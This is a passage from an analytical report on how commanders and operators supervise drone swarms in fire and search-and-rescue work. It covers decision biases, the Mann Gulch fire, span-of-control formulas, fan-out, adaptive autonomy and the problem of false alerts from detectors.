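| At both | 5 |
| At neither | 15 |

Blood tests and the commanders' own ratings showed more stress at the sinkhole. Butler and colleagues suggest that stress pushed the commanders back towards rules just when they needed to weigh the options. But the commanders may have been reacting to the size of the risk, since sending someone down a hole with no way back up is a much bigger gamble than leaving out a second hose crew. The study cannot show which explanation is right because it compared only two scenarios.

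If the drones find an injured walker on the hillside and the only quick route breaks a safety rule, the commander has to decide under the conditions in which most of Butler's commanders kept to procedure. To decide whether to break the rule, the commander would need to know what the crew would face on the way in and whether they could get out, as well as what state the walker is in.

### Accepting too much or rejecting too much

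Two commanders can know the same amount about a fire and still make opposite mistakes. Catherwood, Edgar and colleagues (2012) found in *Fire alarm or false alarm?!* that some firefighters in training exercises tended to accept information as true (a liberal bias), while others tended to reject it (a conservative bias). Only 6 of the 50 firefighters showed neither bias.

The method uses true and false statements about an exercise, such as "there were six persons unaccounted for". Suppose there are 12 of each. One commander accepts all 12 true statements but also six false ones. Another rejects all 12 false statements but also six true ones. Both get 18 of 24 right, so they would have the same simple score.

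Sallis, Catherwood and colleagues (2022), in *Situation Awareness and Habitual or Resting Bias*, tested 19 experienced UK commanders in two realistic exercises about a year apart, a school fire and a fire at a care facility. The commanders could lose status and pay if they performed badly. In the first exercise, 12 tended to reject too much information and seven tended to accept too much. In the second, 12 tended to reject too much, six tended to accept too much, and one showed no bias.

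Sallis and colleagues conclude that people may return to a habitual bias under pressure. Commanders' bias scores in the two exercises correlated only modestly (0.335, p = 0.046). Eleven of the 19 commanders showed the same bias in both exercises (eight tended to reject too much and three to accept too much), but chance alone would have produced about ten, given the totals in each exercise. These results give only weak support for labelling a particular commander as one type or the other.

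The commanders' confidence did not correlate significantly with their knowledge in either exercise. Their knowledge varied from one year to the next, while their confidence stayed fairly consistent. They all answered the questions after the exercise, so memory may have affected the scores. Even so, it would be unwise to use a commander's confidence to decide how much checking a swarm's report needs.

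Either bias could cause a commander to miss the person on the hillside. A commander who rejects too much might dismiss the warm shape as a boulder, and would need reasons to take a true report seriously, such as the live picture or a matching record from a second drone. One who accepts too much might believe the map when it shades the gully as searched. That commander would need reasons to doubt it, such as the drone that passed the same spot and recorded nothing, or a mark on the map over ground where trees hid the view.

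If the software hides weak detections, commanders who accept too much have fewer false reports to believe, but those who reject too much lose evidence that might have changed their minds, so a single setting cannot serve both. Since a commander's bias may change from one incident to the next, making both kinds of evidence easy to reach would be safer than giving each commander a personal display. Sallis and colleagues did not test displays, but they have put their method into online training so that firefighters can learn about their own tendencies.

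### Mann Gulch

A commander can also read a fire correctly but lose control because the crew do not understand the orders. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) analyses a fire that killed 13 men in Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, landed there that afternoon and joined a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone. Their only radio broke on landing.

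The crew expected a "10:00 fire", meaning one they could surround by ten the next morning. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead with the ranger and grew worried about the thick forest. He told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the crew across the gulch and down towards the river. Dodge stopped to eat before rejoining them, and one of the crew took photographs. Both made the fire look less serious than it was.

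Dodge then saw that the fire had crossed the gulch about 200 yards ahead and was coming towards them. He turned the crew round and sent them up the steep slope. As the fire gained on them, he told them to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down on the ground it had burned, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others escaped through a gap in the ridge.

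Weick argues that the crew lost their understanding of the fire and their structure as a group at the same time. Hellman normally walked at the back, repeating orders and checking that everyone understood them. Once he was leading, nobody did that job. The line stretched out, and smoke and noise kept the men from comparing what they saw. Only Dodge had seen the fire cross the gulch, so to the others he seemed to be turning them away from safety for no reason. Weick suggests that when Dodge told the firefighters to throw away their tools, they stopped feeling like a crew and each man looked after himself.

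The sequence of events is better established than what the men were thinking. Weick relied on a book by Norman Maclean, who began researching the fire almost three decades later and could interview only two survivors. Most of the men whose thinking Weick describes had died. The noise, the slope and the speed of the fire might have overwhelmed a close-knit crew too. But Weick's account fits the survivors' actions reasonably well, since the two who escaped through the ridge had stayed together. Later research has also built on the account, including *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020), a study of the Arizona fire that killed 19 firefighters in 2013.

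A drone over Mann Gulch could have shown Dodge several minutes earlier that the fire had crossed, but the rest of his crew still would not have known. Sensing swarms could make this problem more common, because they can give the commander a far more current picture than the crews have. A crew told only to "turn back" may assume the commander has made a mistake, especially if the path ahead looks clear. If the order includes the reason, "fire has crossed the track 200 metres above you", the crew can check it against what they see and correct the commander if the map is wrong. Someone also has to make sure the message arrived, as Hellman would have done from the back of the line.

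### Missing information and overload

Commanders often receive a lot of information but little of what they need. Murphy, Bergström and Gyllencruetz (2025), in *Rural hospital incident command leaders' perceptions of disaster preparedness*, interviewed 15 members of command groups at three hospitals in northern Sweden. The interviewees described getting many reports from emergency services, the media and social media, but little reliable information. They relied on established channels and on people they knew. Even then, people could misunderstand each other's terms. One participant had discovered that the hospital and nearby municipalities used the same name for different states of readiness, the hospital for its lowest and the municipalities for their highest.

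*Prehospital major incident management* (Hugelius, Edelbring and Blomberg, 2021) reports similar accounts from 15 Swedish ambulance commanders who had managed incidents including bus crashes, a bridge collapse and terrorist attacks. The first message from dispatch was vague, and they had to make quick decisions from fragments of information. One advised taking 20 or 30 seconds on arrival to assess the scene before doing anything else. Remote senior advisers did not always help, because they could not grasp the scene and often became involved after the hardest decisions had been made. A swarm operator in a remote control room could have the same trouble.

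A swarm would add to the flow of reports, so its value depends on whether and when it answers a question the commander has. The positions and battery levels of forty drones do not show whether the farmhouses are empty. *A retrospective observational study of medical incident command and decision-making* (Rimstad and Sollid, 2015) reconstructs the six-and-a-half-hour medical response to the 2011 Oslo bombing. The ambulance and medical commanders made most of their critical decisions in the first 30 minutes, but the uncertainties were greatest after that, while crews were still searching the buildings.

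One of the two researchers had been the medical commander that day, so the study is unusually detailed but also reflects a participant's view of his own decisions. If the timing is typical, a complete map after 40 minutes would come too late for the first decisions, though it could help to correct them. In Oslo, the commanders at first expected many more badly injured people inside the buildings than there were. An early, rough list of the buildings nobody had checked yet might have been more useful than a polished report later.

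### Where the rule of five came from

Incident command usually assigns about five people to each supervisor, a figure older than the system itself. In the early 1920s the British general Sir Ian Hamilton drew on military history and his own experience to recommend groups of three near the top of an organisation and six near the bottom. The management theorist V. A. Graicunas then sought a theoretical basis for such limits in his paper *Relationship in Organization*. Nickols (2011) notes in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* that Graicunas settled on a maximum of five subordinates, and probably four in most cases.

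Graicunas counted the possible relationships among a supervisor and n subordinates. The supervisor has n one-to-one relationships with them, and the subordinates have n(n − 1) with each other, counting each direction separately. The supervisor may also deal with each subordinate in the presence of any combination of the others, which adds n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1). The total is n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1), or 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 222 for six. The total grows quickly, but it doesn't measure how many of these relationships a supervisor has to attend to on a given day.

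The figure reached the fire service through California. Firehouse's *Introduction to Incident Management System* traces incident command to the wildfires of the 1970s, when agencies that rarely worked together had no common reporting structure. An *Introduction to the Incident Command System* posted on a hobby website justifies the range of three to seven by citing a "basic management axiom" and experience. FEMA accepts that effective incident management often needs a very different ratio. Researchers largely lost interest in the idea. Zoller and Muldoon (2020) explain in *Journey of a concept* that too many factors affect the right span for anyone to study it well, although they think the idea still has value.

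Decades of experience are a good reason to keep the rule for crews. Whether it also applies to drones depends on which part of supervising people uses up the supervisor's capacity, and that experience does not show which part it is. Hamilton and Graicunas were thinking of human subordinates, who need explanations, may disagree with one another and get tired. Drones do not need rest or persuasion, and their software handles most of the relationships between them. Graicunas's formula gives about 22 trillion relationships for forty subordinates, a figure that is not useful for understanding a swarm.

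If dealing with people is the main burden, one person could supervise many more drones than firefighters. But human subordinates are easier to supervise in some ways. A good sector commander stays off the radio when nothing has changed, calls at once when something has, and queries an order that makes no sense. Drones report constantly unless someone has written rules to limit their reports, and they may carry out a mistaken order exactly as given. If the main burden is listening and checking, even five drones could be too many. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working at an acceptable standard, therefore has to be measured separately.

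### Habits formed without a swarm

The commanders in these studies developed their habits when collecting information was slow and risky. At one factory fire in Klein's study, the officer began to walk round the building, saw flames coming through a wall and stopped to fight them there, because finishing the circuit would have let the fire grow. At a restaurant, another officer went down to a basement to find the fire before calling for hoses, then lost time running back up to fetch the crew. Drones could make the first look round much faster and safer, at least outdoors. Commanders might then make better first decisions, or they might keep waiting for one more picture. Records of past fires cannot show which would happen, because those commanders could not get information so easily.

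Past incidents also cannot show how well commanders would recognise a swarm's mistakes. The officer who left the house before the floor collapsed had been inside enough burning buildings to know that something was wrong. Few commanders have seen enough swarm searches to sense when a map shows suspiciously little, or when a detector is silent for some reason other than having nothing to detect. To learn this, they would also need to find out afterwards whether the map was right, and often they will not if the drones report an empty hillside and nobody goes to look. Until they have that experience, using a swarm may be closer to the pumping station than to an ordinary house fire, and commanders may need more time and advice than their record at familiar fires suggests.

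## How many machines one person can supervise

If a drone can work alone for a minute at a time, its operator has a minute to attend to other drones. Since the early 2000s, researchers have used this idea to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at once. For robots that need individual attention, most experiments suggest a limit of about a dozen or fewer. The limit depends heavily on how long each robot can work alone and how quickly the operator notices that it needs help.

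### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich note in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a robot left unattended works usefully for a while, then meets an obstacle, runs out of instructions or drifts off course. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user then needs to get it working properly again, including the time to work out what is wrong.

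Each robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it needs the user for IT of that. Dividing the length of the cycle by the time the user spends on one robot gives the number of robots that fit into it:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can search for 60 seconds before it needs help, and the operator takes 10 seconds to help it. Fan-out is 60 / 10 + 1, or 7. Six drones work alone while the operator helps the seventh, and the operator gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

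That operator is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, five drones would already take up 71 per cent of the operator's time.

Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but a change that improves one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for much longer, but the user would spend so long writing the instructions that the gain would disappear. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but a drone that crossed the hillside slowly would be of little use to the walker.

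### What waiting costs

Real drones do not need help in a neat rota. Two may need it at once, or one may be stuck for some time before anybody notices. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the time a drone spends waiting for the operator's attention (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 10 seconds before the operator starts to help, fan-out falls from 7 to 4, because 60 / (10 + 10) + 1 = 4.

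The formula counts the time a drone spends waiting for the operator as time the operator spends working on it. This is reasonable when the operator has not noticed the drone's problem. But when the operator is busy with another drone, the formula counts the same time twice, once as work on one drone and once as waiting for the other. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction.

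They tested the idea with 12 people, most of them serving or trainee officers, who each supervised four simulated drones on a military strike mission. Unexpected events forced the operators to change the plan 7 times in the easier half-hour session and 13 times in the harder one. Each person used one of four planning displays, with three people per display. The first was a table of text, the second showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline, and the third added computer recommendations for avoiding busy periods. With the fourth, software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

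Including the waiting times cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The cut was 36 per cent even when software did the arming and firing. Most of the delay came from problems that operators failed to notice. These accounted for 63 per cent of the total in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, where the total also included the time operators spent solving problems. Operators with computer recommendations struggled most in the harder session, because they spent spare moments perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

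With only three people per display, the ranking of the four designs is unreliable. The size of the delay from unnoticed problems is more useful. It suggests that a swarm display may increase fan-out more by helping an operator see that a drone is stuck than by helping them fix it faster.

The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on trust. Olsen and Goodrich point out that users who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time in practice. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate.

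If a drone can work unattended for 60 seconds, an operator who checks each one after 30 seconds has a fan-out of 30 / 10 + 1 under the basic formula, or 4 instead of 7. An operator who trusts the same drone for 90 seconds leaves it stuck for 30 seconds. In the experiment for *Fan-Out Revisited*, the two most common older models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

### Orders to a whole group

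All these formulas add up the attention each robot needs separately, so they work only when the robots are largely independent. If the robots have to cooperate closely and the operator coordinates them, one person may be able to supervise far fewer than the formulas predict. *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, by Wang, Lewis and Chien, mentions a task in which two remotely driven robots push a box together, and coordinating them takes up all of the operator's attention.

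One person can supervise many more robots if the robots coordinate themselves. An operator who sends one order to a group of twenty drones spends ten seconds on the group, the same as on a single drone. With the figures from the first example, that operator could manage seven groups, or 140 drones. Doubling the size of each group would double the number of drones without adding to the operator's work, so fan-out now measures how many groups a person can direct and doesn't limit how many drones each group contains.

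The formulas also assume that neglect can only lower performance. But a swarm that follows local rules may do better if the operator leaves it alone for a while after an order, because it may need time to settle and stepping in too early can disrupt it.

Some designers aim for "scale invariance", meaning that an operator can manage a swarm effectively whatever its size because the interface hides the detail of individual robots (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*). This is plausible for giving orders, since sending "Search the gully first" to 400 drones takes no longer than sending it to 40.

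Faults can overwhelm an operator even when the orders are simple. Suppose each drone develops a problem every 20 minutes that only a person can solve, and solving it takes 30 seconds. Forty drones would produce a problem every 30 seconds on average, which would keep the operator busy all the time. Extra drones also bring more possible sightings for somebody to check. So even if giving orders to a large swarm takes no more effort than giving orders to a small one, the large swarm could still overwhelm its operator unless the software also handles most faults and sightings.

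Hunt and colleagues note that heatmaps and other summary displays can reduce workload, but operators often still need to see individual robots, for example to diagnose a fault. Two of the FleetScape pilots asked for an intermediate view, with drones grouped by the building they were inspecting. Xu and colleagues think this could help with larger fleets but warn against grouping drones without considering each one's state. For example, a group of eight should not all get the same order if two are about to run out of battery.

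### Four, eight and twelve robots

The formulas predict that adding robots will stop helping at some point, and researchers tested this in a series of search-and-rescue simulations. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) compared people controlling 4, 8 or 12 simulated ground robots. Performance on the rescue task improved from four robots to eight but got worse from eight to twelve. Workload rose with each increase in team size, while each robot contributed less.

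Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, then split the job to find out which part caused the trouble. One group did the full task, planning the robots' paths and looking for victims through the robots' cameras. A second group only explored, trying to cover as much ground as possible. A third only looked for victims, while the robots followed paths fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues concluded that the results fitted earlier evidence that the limit for direct human control is between 8 and 12 robots.

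Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, identified navigation as the limiting part of the task. With 12 robots, people who had to both navigate and search for victims covered about as much ground as people who only explored, but found only half as many victims as people who only searched. Wang and colleagues therefore recommended automating navigation and leaving people to search for and identify the targets.

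Wang, Lewis and Chien tested 60 people working in pairs, and both members of a pair could control all 24 robots. Half the pairs set the robots' routes themselves, while the other half let software do it and took over only when a robot got stuck. Each session lasted 25 minutes, and none of the participants had controlled robots before.

| Average per pair | People set the routes | Software set the routes |
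|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 639 | 730 |
| Times a victim passed through a camera's view and nobody marked them | 43 | 70 |

The pairs with automated routes found more victims because their robots covered more ground. They did not differ significantly from the other pairs in the number of victims found per square metre. They also missed victims on camera about 62 per cent more often, a much larger increase than the 14 per cent increase in area covered, although robots that kept moving may have filmed the same person more than once.

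In the forest fire, handing navigation to software frees the operator to look at the pictures, but it can also bring them in faster than the operator can look at them. The operator could miss the walker even when the walker appears on a screen and the map correctly shows that ground as covered.

The pairs who set routes by hand had 24 robots, but on average they gave about four of them no route at all and about eight only a single set of waypoints. A fire service that measured its operators by the number of drones assigned to them would miss this. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving users more robots than they can handle and counting, at intervals, how many are working above the chosen standard.

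Pairs of operators who shared control of all 24 robots found more victims than pairs who split them, but also missed more of the victims who appeared on camera. The pairs chose whether to share, so better searchers may have been more willing to do so.

The robots in these simulations needed much more steering than a modern drone does, but FleetScape produced a similar figure. From three trial sessions, Xu and colleagues estimated that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds and that each interaction took 24.8 seconds on average. Following Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, they divided the first number by the second and got 10.6 drones. They regard this as an upper limit that assumes reliable automation. Delayed signals, poor video and real danger would lower it, and they consider 5 to 10 drones more practical.

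The average drone inspected 39.6 points in a fleet of 5, 38.2 in a fleet of 10 and 32.1 in a fleet of 15. Total output therefore rose from about 198 points to 382 and then 482, but the last five drones added much less than the five before them. The site had only 532 points, so some of this slowdown may have come from the fleet running out of points to inspect rather than from the limits of the pilot's attention. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation, and a test of fan-out needs a job big enough to avoid it.

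There are few other estimates. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, reviewed 35 experiments in which one person controlled several robots outside the military. About half compared different numbers of robots, but few tested when adding more stops helping. Two studies from the search-and-rescue series proposed a fan-out of 9, while another found that performance seemed to level off at 6. The review left out swarms with a common goal, so these numbers apply to robots that each have their own task. They are a sensible starting point for estimating how many drones one person can steer or rescue individually, but they do not limit the size of a swarm that operates mostly on its own.

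### When the swarm grows or shrinks

The fleet on the hillside would not stay at forty, because drones land to recharge, break down or leave for another part of the fire. Hunt and colleagues ran two online studies, with 34 people in total, on how such changes affect someone watching a swarm.

The participants watched seven-second clips in which simulated drones in four colours flocked across a map. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. The participants then named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people saw 4 to 20 drones at a time, and the number either stayed the same from one clip to the next or changed by two. In the second, 18 people saw 8 to 24 drones, with changes of 4, 8, 12 or 16. Hunt and colleagues compared the answers people gave just after a change with their answers for the same number of drones when there had been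 no change.

People rated their workload at or above the comparison after a drop of two drones, and at or below it after a rise of two. For example, 12 drones tended to feel harder after a clip with 14 than after a clip with 10. Accuracy hardly changed. Changes of four drones produced a similar but weaker pattern.

With jumps of eight or more, the differences in workload faded and accuracy changed instead. People named the right colour less often after a large increase and more often after a large decrease. Some said big jumps were surprising or that they had felt panicked, and one reported "a bit of a relief" when the number dropped.

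Hunt and colleagues conclude that effort lingers after a small reduction, that small increases ease people in, and that a large jump resets them. The last conclusion does not fit their prediction very well, because they had expected workload to differ more from the comparison after larger jumps, and it differed less. They report averages and standard errors but no significance tests.

A simpler explanation for the workload ratings is that people repeat their previous rating when two clips look much the same. Someone who has just rated 14 drones as a 5 may well give 12 drones a 5 too, and someone who has just rated 10 drones as a 4 may repeat the 4. A jump of eight drones is obvious enough to make people reconsider. If this is what happened, the pattern comes from how people use a seven-point scale and does not require any effort to have lingered. Measuring heart rate or pupil size during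 the clips could help separate the two explanations.

Participants in the study also only watched the drones and never had to decide where to send them. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Seven seconds is too short for people to tire or for a backlog to grow.

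They suggest that designers add drones a few at a time and, when removing them, remove enough to reset how burdened the operator feels. Adding drones gradually has little downside and seems worth trying. Taking eight drones off a search to make the operator feel less burdened would need much stronger evidence.

### Letting the swarm adjust to its operator

Adaptive autonomy changes how much the drones do for themselves without changing the size of the fleet. Software estimates the operator's workload and moves tasks between the person and the machines. Questionnaires such as NASA-TLX cannot provide this estimate, since people fill them in afterwards. Longo lists four signals that such systems use instead: electrical activity in the brain, variation in heart rate, breathing and eye movements. Hunt and colleagues add pupil size.

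To build such a system, developers would typically record these signals while people do easy and hard versions of a task, then train a program to distinguish the two. During a mission, the program scores the operator's signals every few seconds. If the score stays above a set level, the drones might start choosing their own routes or recovering from lost GPS without operator input. The score is only an indirect estimate of mental effort, because the signals have other causes. Pupils also widen in dim light, and an operator who has just run to the command vehicle will have a fast pulse.

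Longo's 2026 review cites studies from aviation, human-robot interaction and brain research suggesting that this kind of monitoring can help prevent overload and fatigue. Longo calls it promising, and the Dutch project behind the review is exploring it for swarms. Hunt and colleagues mention proposed adaptive systems, including a 2024 design by Abioye and colleagues that estimates workload from brain activity measured with near-infrared light. Extra automation does not reliably help, whatever triggers it. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski found that it reduced workload or improved performance in some experiments but brought no improvement in others.

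An estimate of workload can also miss a loss of awareness. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the delay occurred while a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else. A workload monitor might have found the operator calm and changed nothing. Software that measured how long each drone had been waiting would have detected the problem without body sensors.

Longo's first objection is that the operator may not know why control has shifted or what triggered it, even though the software measures the operator closely. Suppose the drones start filtering out the faintest warm shapes because the operator's pulse has risen. The operator and the incident commander would both think the operator was still seeing every possible walker. Longo recommends that operators be able to see when and why a shift happens, and to reverse it.

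That is reasonable, but it gives an overloaded person one more message to read. It would be safer to agree before the mission which tasks may shift to the software. Route planning and returns for charging could shift automatically, while the threshold for reporting a person stays where the commander set it. The commander should also hear about any shift, since it changes who makes decisions during the busiest part of the incident.

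Loss of skill is a slower problem. If software takes over whenever the work becomes difficult, operators practise mainly on the easy parts and are less ready when the software fails. Longo is especially concerned about moral judgement, because operators may remain responsible for decisions they no longer learn to make. Longo proposes keeping operators involved and trained instead of treating them as an emergency backup. For a fire service, that would mean regular exercises with the adaptive functions switched off. These would take time, but crews already drill for equipment failure.

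Body sensors also produce records about staff. A service might collect heart data to prevent fatigue and later use it to decide who gets promoted. Firefighters may find it hard to refuse when a senior officer asks them to wear a sensor. If developers train the software only on people with typical patterns of attention and stress, it could misread everyone else. It might then take tasks away from competent operators or mark them as unfit.

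Longo calls for clear rules on consent, privacy and what the organisation may do with the data, and argues that a better screen cannot solve a problem created by the organisation's records. Deleting the signals after each mission would remove much of the temptation to misuse them. Adjusting the software to each person might reduce the misreadings but would require collecting more data about that person.

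### Too little to do

A highly automated swarm can leave its operator with too little to do, although adaptive autonomy and fan-out are usually discussed as ways to deal with overload. If each drone can work alone for ten minutes and then needs ten seconds of help, the formula gives a fan-out of 61. An operator with only five such drones would have about five seconds of work in every minute.

Cummings and Mitchell note that situation awareness can fall when workload is high, but also when it is low, through boredom and complacency. Hunt and colleagues also warn that too little work may harm an operator's engagement and vigilance. This matters in a search because the important moment may come after the drones have found nothing for an hour.

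Supervisors also need some spare time. A computer simulation of operator teams by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggested that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity. Spare time also lets supervisors respond to unexpected events, such as the ranger's call about four people at the upper hut. The best workload probably changes during a mission. Hunt and colleagues cite a study of drone control in which people performed better when their workload varied over time than when it stayed constant.

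An adaptive system could therefore hand work back to the operator during quiet periods, provided the work is useful. For example, the operator could review video from the wooded gully, where the detector misses half the people. This would keep them involved in the search and might find the walker, whereas pressing a button every few minutes would show only that they were awake.

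## Alerts, false alarms and alert fatigue

Alerts can use up all of an operator's spare time, even when the detector is accurate. Most of the ground in a search is empty, so the detector has thousands of chances to raise a false alert for every chance to raise a true one. Checking false alerts takes time, and after enough of them people may respond more slowly, less often or less carefully, which researchers call alert fatigue.

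### Why a good detector raises mostly false alerts

Suppose forty drones together check 1,200 image tiles a minute, each tile a small square of a larger picture. One tile in 12,000 shows a person. The detector flags 95 per cent of the tiles with a person and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of those without.

On average, 0.1 tiles a minute show a person, and the detector flags 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 of them. It also raises about 1,200 × 0.005 = 6 false alerts a minute on the empty tiles. Only 0.095 / 6.095, or 1.6 per cent, of the alerts are real, although the detector classifies about 99.5 per cent of tiles correctly. If each alert takes 15 seconds to check, every minute of searching produces 91 seconds of checking, so after twenty minutes the operator is more than ten minutes behind.

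The positive predictive value of a warning system is the share of its warnings that are true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that this share is often low, even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, because the danger is usually so rare.

The swarm could instead raise an alert only when two drones flag the same tile. It would have to look at each tile twice, so it would cover 600 new tiles a minute. Both drones would flag a person 0.95 × 0.95 = 90 per cent of the time, which gives 0.045 true alerts a minute. If their errors are independent, both would wrongly flag only one empty tile in 40,000 (0.005 × 0.005), which gives 0.015 false alerts a minute. About 75 per cent of the alerts would then be real, and the operator would get one about every 17 minutes.

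But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A boulder that has been in the sun all day looks warm to both drones, so the second repeats the first's mistake. Even a few such boulders undo much of the gain from using a second drone.

| Share of a drone's false flags that come from objects which fool both drones | False alerts per minute | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 75% |
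| 1 in 100 | 0.045 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.31 | 13% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 3% |

A second look therefore helps most when it differs from the first, for example from another angle, with another kind of camera, or an hour later when the rock has cooled. If a second drone visits only the tiles that the first one flagged, it has about six places a minute to check instead of 600, and the swarm covers nearly as much ground as before. But with these figures, the second drone will reject a correct alert for about five of every hundred tiles that show a person.

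### Rocks, branches and a missing hiker

A real search produced worse results than the invented example. In April 2023 a 60-year-old hiker went missing in the mountains of Nara, Japan, and drone teams later collected 98.9 gigabytes of photographs and video. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) describe turning this into 18,759 images and running two kinds of software on them. A program that picks out unusual colours flagged 5,234 images, and the reviewers checked them all and forwarded none to the search team. Two versions of a detector trained to recognise people flagged 1,522 and 1,377 images, and the reviewers forwarded four. According to *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023), the family ended the private search on 30 May with the hiker still missing.

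The later version of the detector had found 91 per cent of the people in a standard set of test pictures, and 83 per cent of its detections were correct. In the forest it often labelled branches, bushes and rocks as people and failed to recognise members of the search team. This was partly because there were far fewer people to find in the forest than in the test pictures. Manzini and Murphy also blame the training pictures, in which people often wear clean, bright clothes and stand on trails or open ground, whereas lost people are often muddy and have looked for shelter.

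A simulation can inadvertently leave out the rarity of real incidents. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) ran 255 simulated missions in which up to five drones looked for a fire, a road collision or an oil spill, and the drones located the incident in 244 of them. A typical mission also gave the operator 37 pictures to look at, of which between 57 and 95 per cent showed the incident, depending on its type. Checking 37 pictures at 15 seconds each takes more than nine minutes, about as long as the mission. Every map contained an incident, however, and on a map without one, every picture the drones reported would have been a false alert.

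### Compliance and reliance

False alerts and missed detections lead to different mistakes. Researchers use "compliance" for acting on an alert and "reliance" for carrying on with other work when there isn't one. Compliance fails when an operator who has opened two hundred pictures of rocks ignores the next alert, which could show the walker. After a quiet hour, the same operator may rely too much on the lack of alerts and stop watching the video, so nobody sees the walker whom the detector missed. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) makes a similar distinction between distrust of a system that often raises false alarms and complacency about one that usually works.

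Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses, so alerts become more reliable and silence becomes less so. Operators are likely to notice only the improvement, because they see every false alert but seldom learn about a miss. Experience therefore helps them adjust their trust in alerts much more than their trust in silence.

Too many false alerts can also keep an operator from looking for things the detector missed. Someone with 91 seconds of checking to do every minute has no time to watch the video feeds that have no alerts, however much or little they trust the detector.

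Compliance is easier to measure than reliance, since researchers can count and time people's responses to alerts. To study reliance, they need to know what people do when there is no alert. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, studied where pilots looked while using an imperfect warning aid. Researchers could do the same in a trial with real drones.

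### Crying wolf in the laboratory

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied how warnings lose credibility when the danger does not arrive, and named this the false alarm effect. The experiments varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and whether people could protect themselves. They also tested whether explaining a false alarm restored credibility. An earlier experiment by Hess and Breznitz illustrates the laboratory method. They told 96 people to expect an electric shock in six minutes and recorded their heart rates while they waited. Half the group also had a stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. In those last 30 seconds, their heart rates showed less fear than those of the people who had only waited.

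That experiment studied fear and relief, not false alarms. This kind of research is hard to apply to drones because an operator who opens a picture of a rock is in no danger and has many other things to do. A fall in fear may therefore not predict whether they will open the next picture.

*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) describes an experiment closer to an operator's job. In it, 138 students worked on a main task while alarms went off, and 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly half when half were true. The other 10 per cent tended to answer all or none. The urgency of the alarms and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

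Matching is a poor strategy if people cannot tell true alarms from false ones. When 75 per cent are true, someone who always responds is right 75 per cent of the time, but someone who responds to a random 75 per cent of them is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent of the time. With the detector on the hillside, an operator who matched would answer fewer than two alerts in a hundred and would almost certainly ignore the one that showed the walker. Bliss did not test alarms that unreliable, and a firefighter who knows a life is at stake might try harder than a student. Even then, the operator would not have time to answer every alert.

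Explaining false alarms may help operators keep responding to alerts. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing by Brenda Mackie on warnings to the public, reports that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. But they become less likely to prepare for hazards that produce many false alarms. Mackie's thesis on Australian bushfires, *Warning Fatigue* (2013), says people take the cry-wolf effect for granted. An operator who gets six alerts a minute is in a very different position from residents who hear a few warnings each summer, but a drone could still give a short reason when it withdraws an alert, such as "rock, has not cooled or moved in ten minutes".

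### The 70 per cent rule

People may do better without a detector if it gives too many false alerts. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon compared 16 studies in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid. People tended to do worse with the aid than alone when it was less than about 70 per cent reliable.

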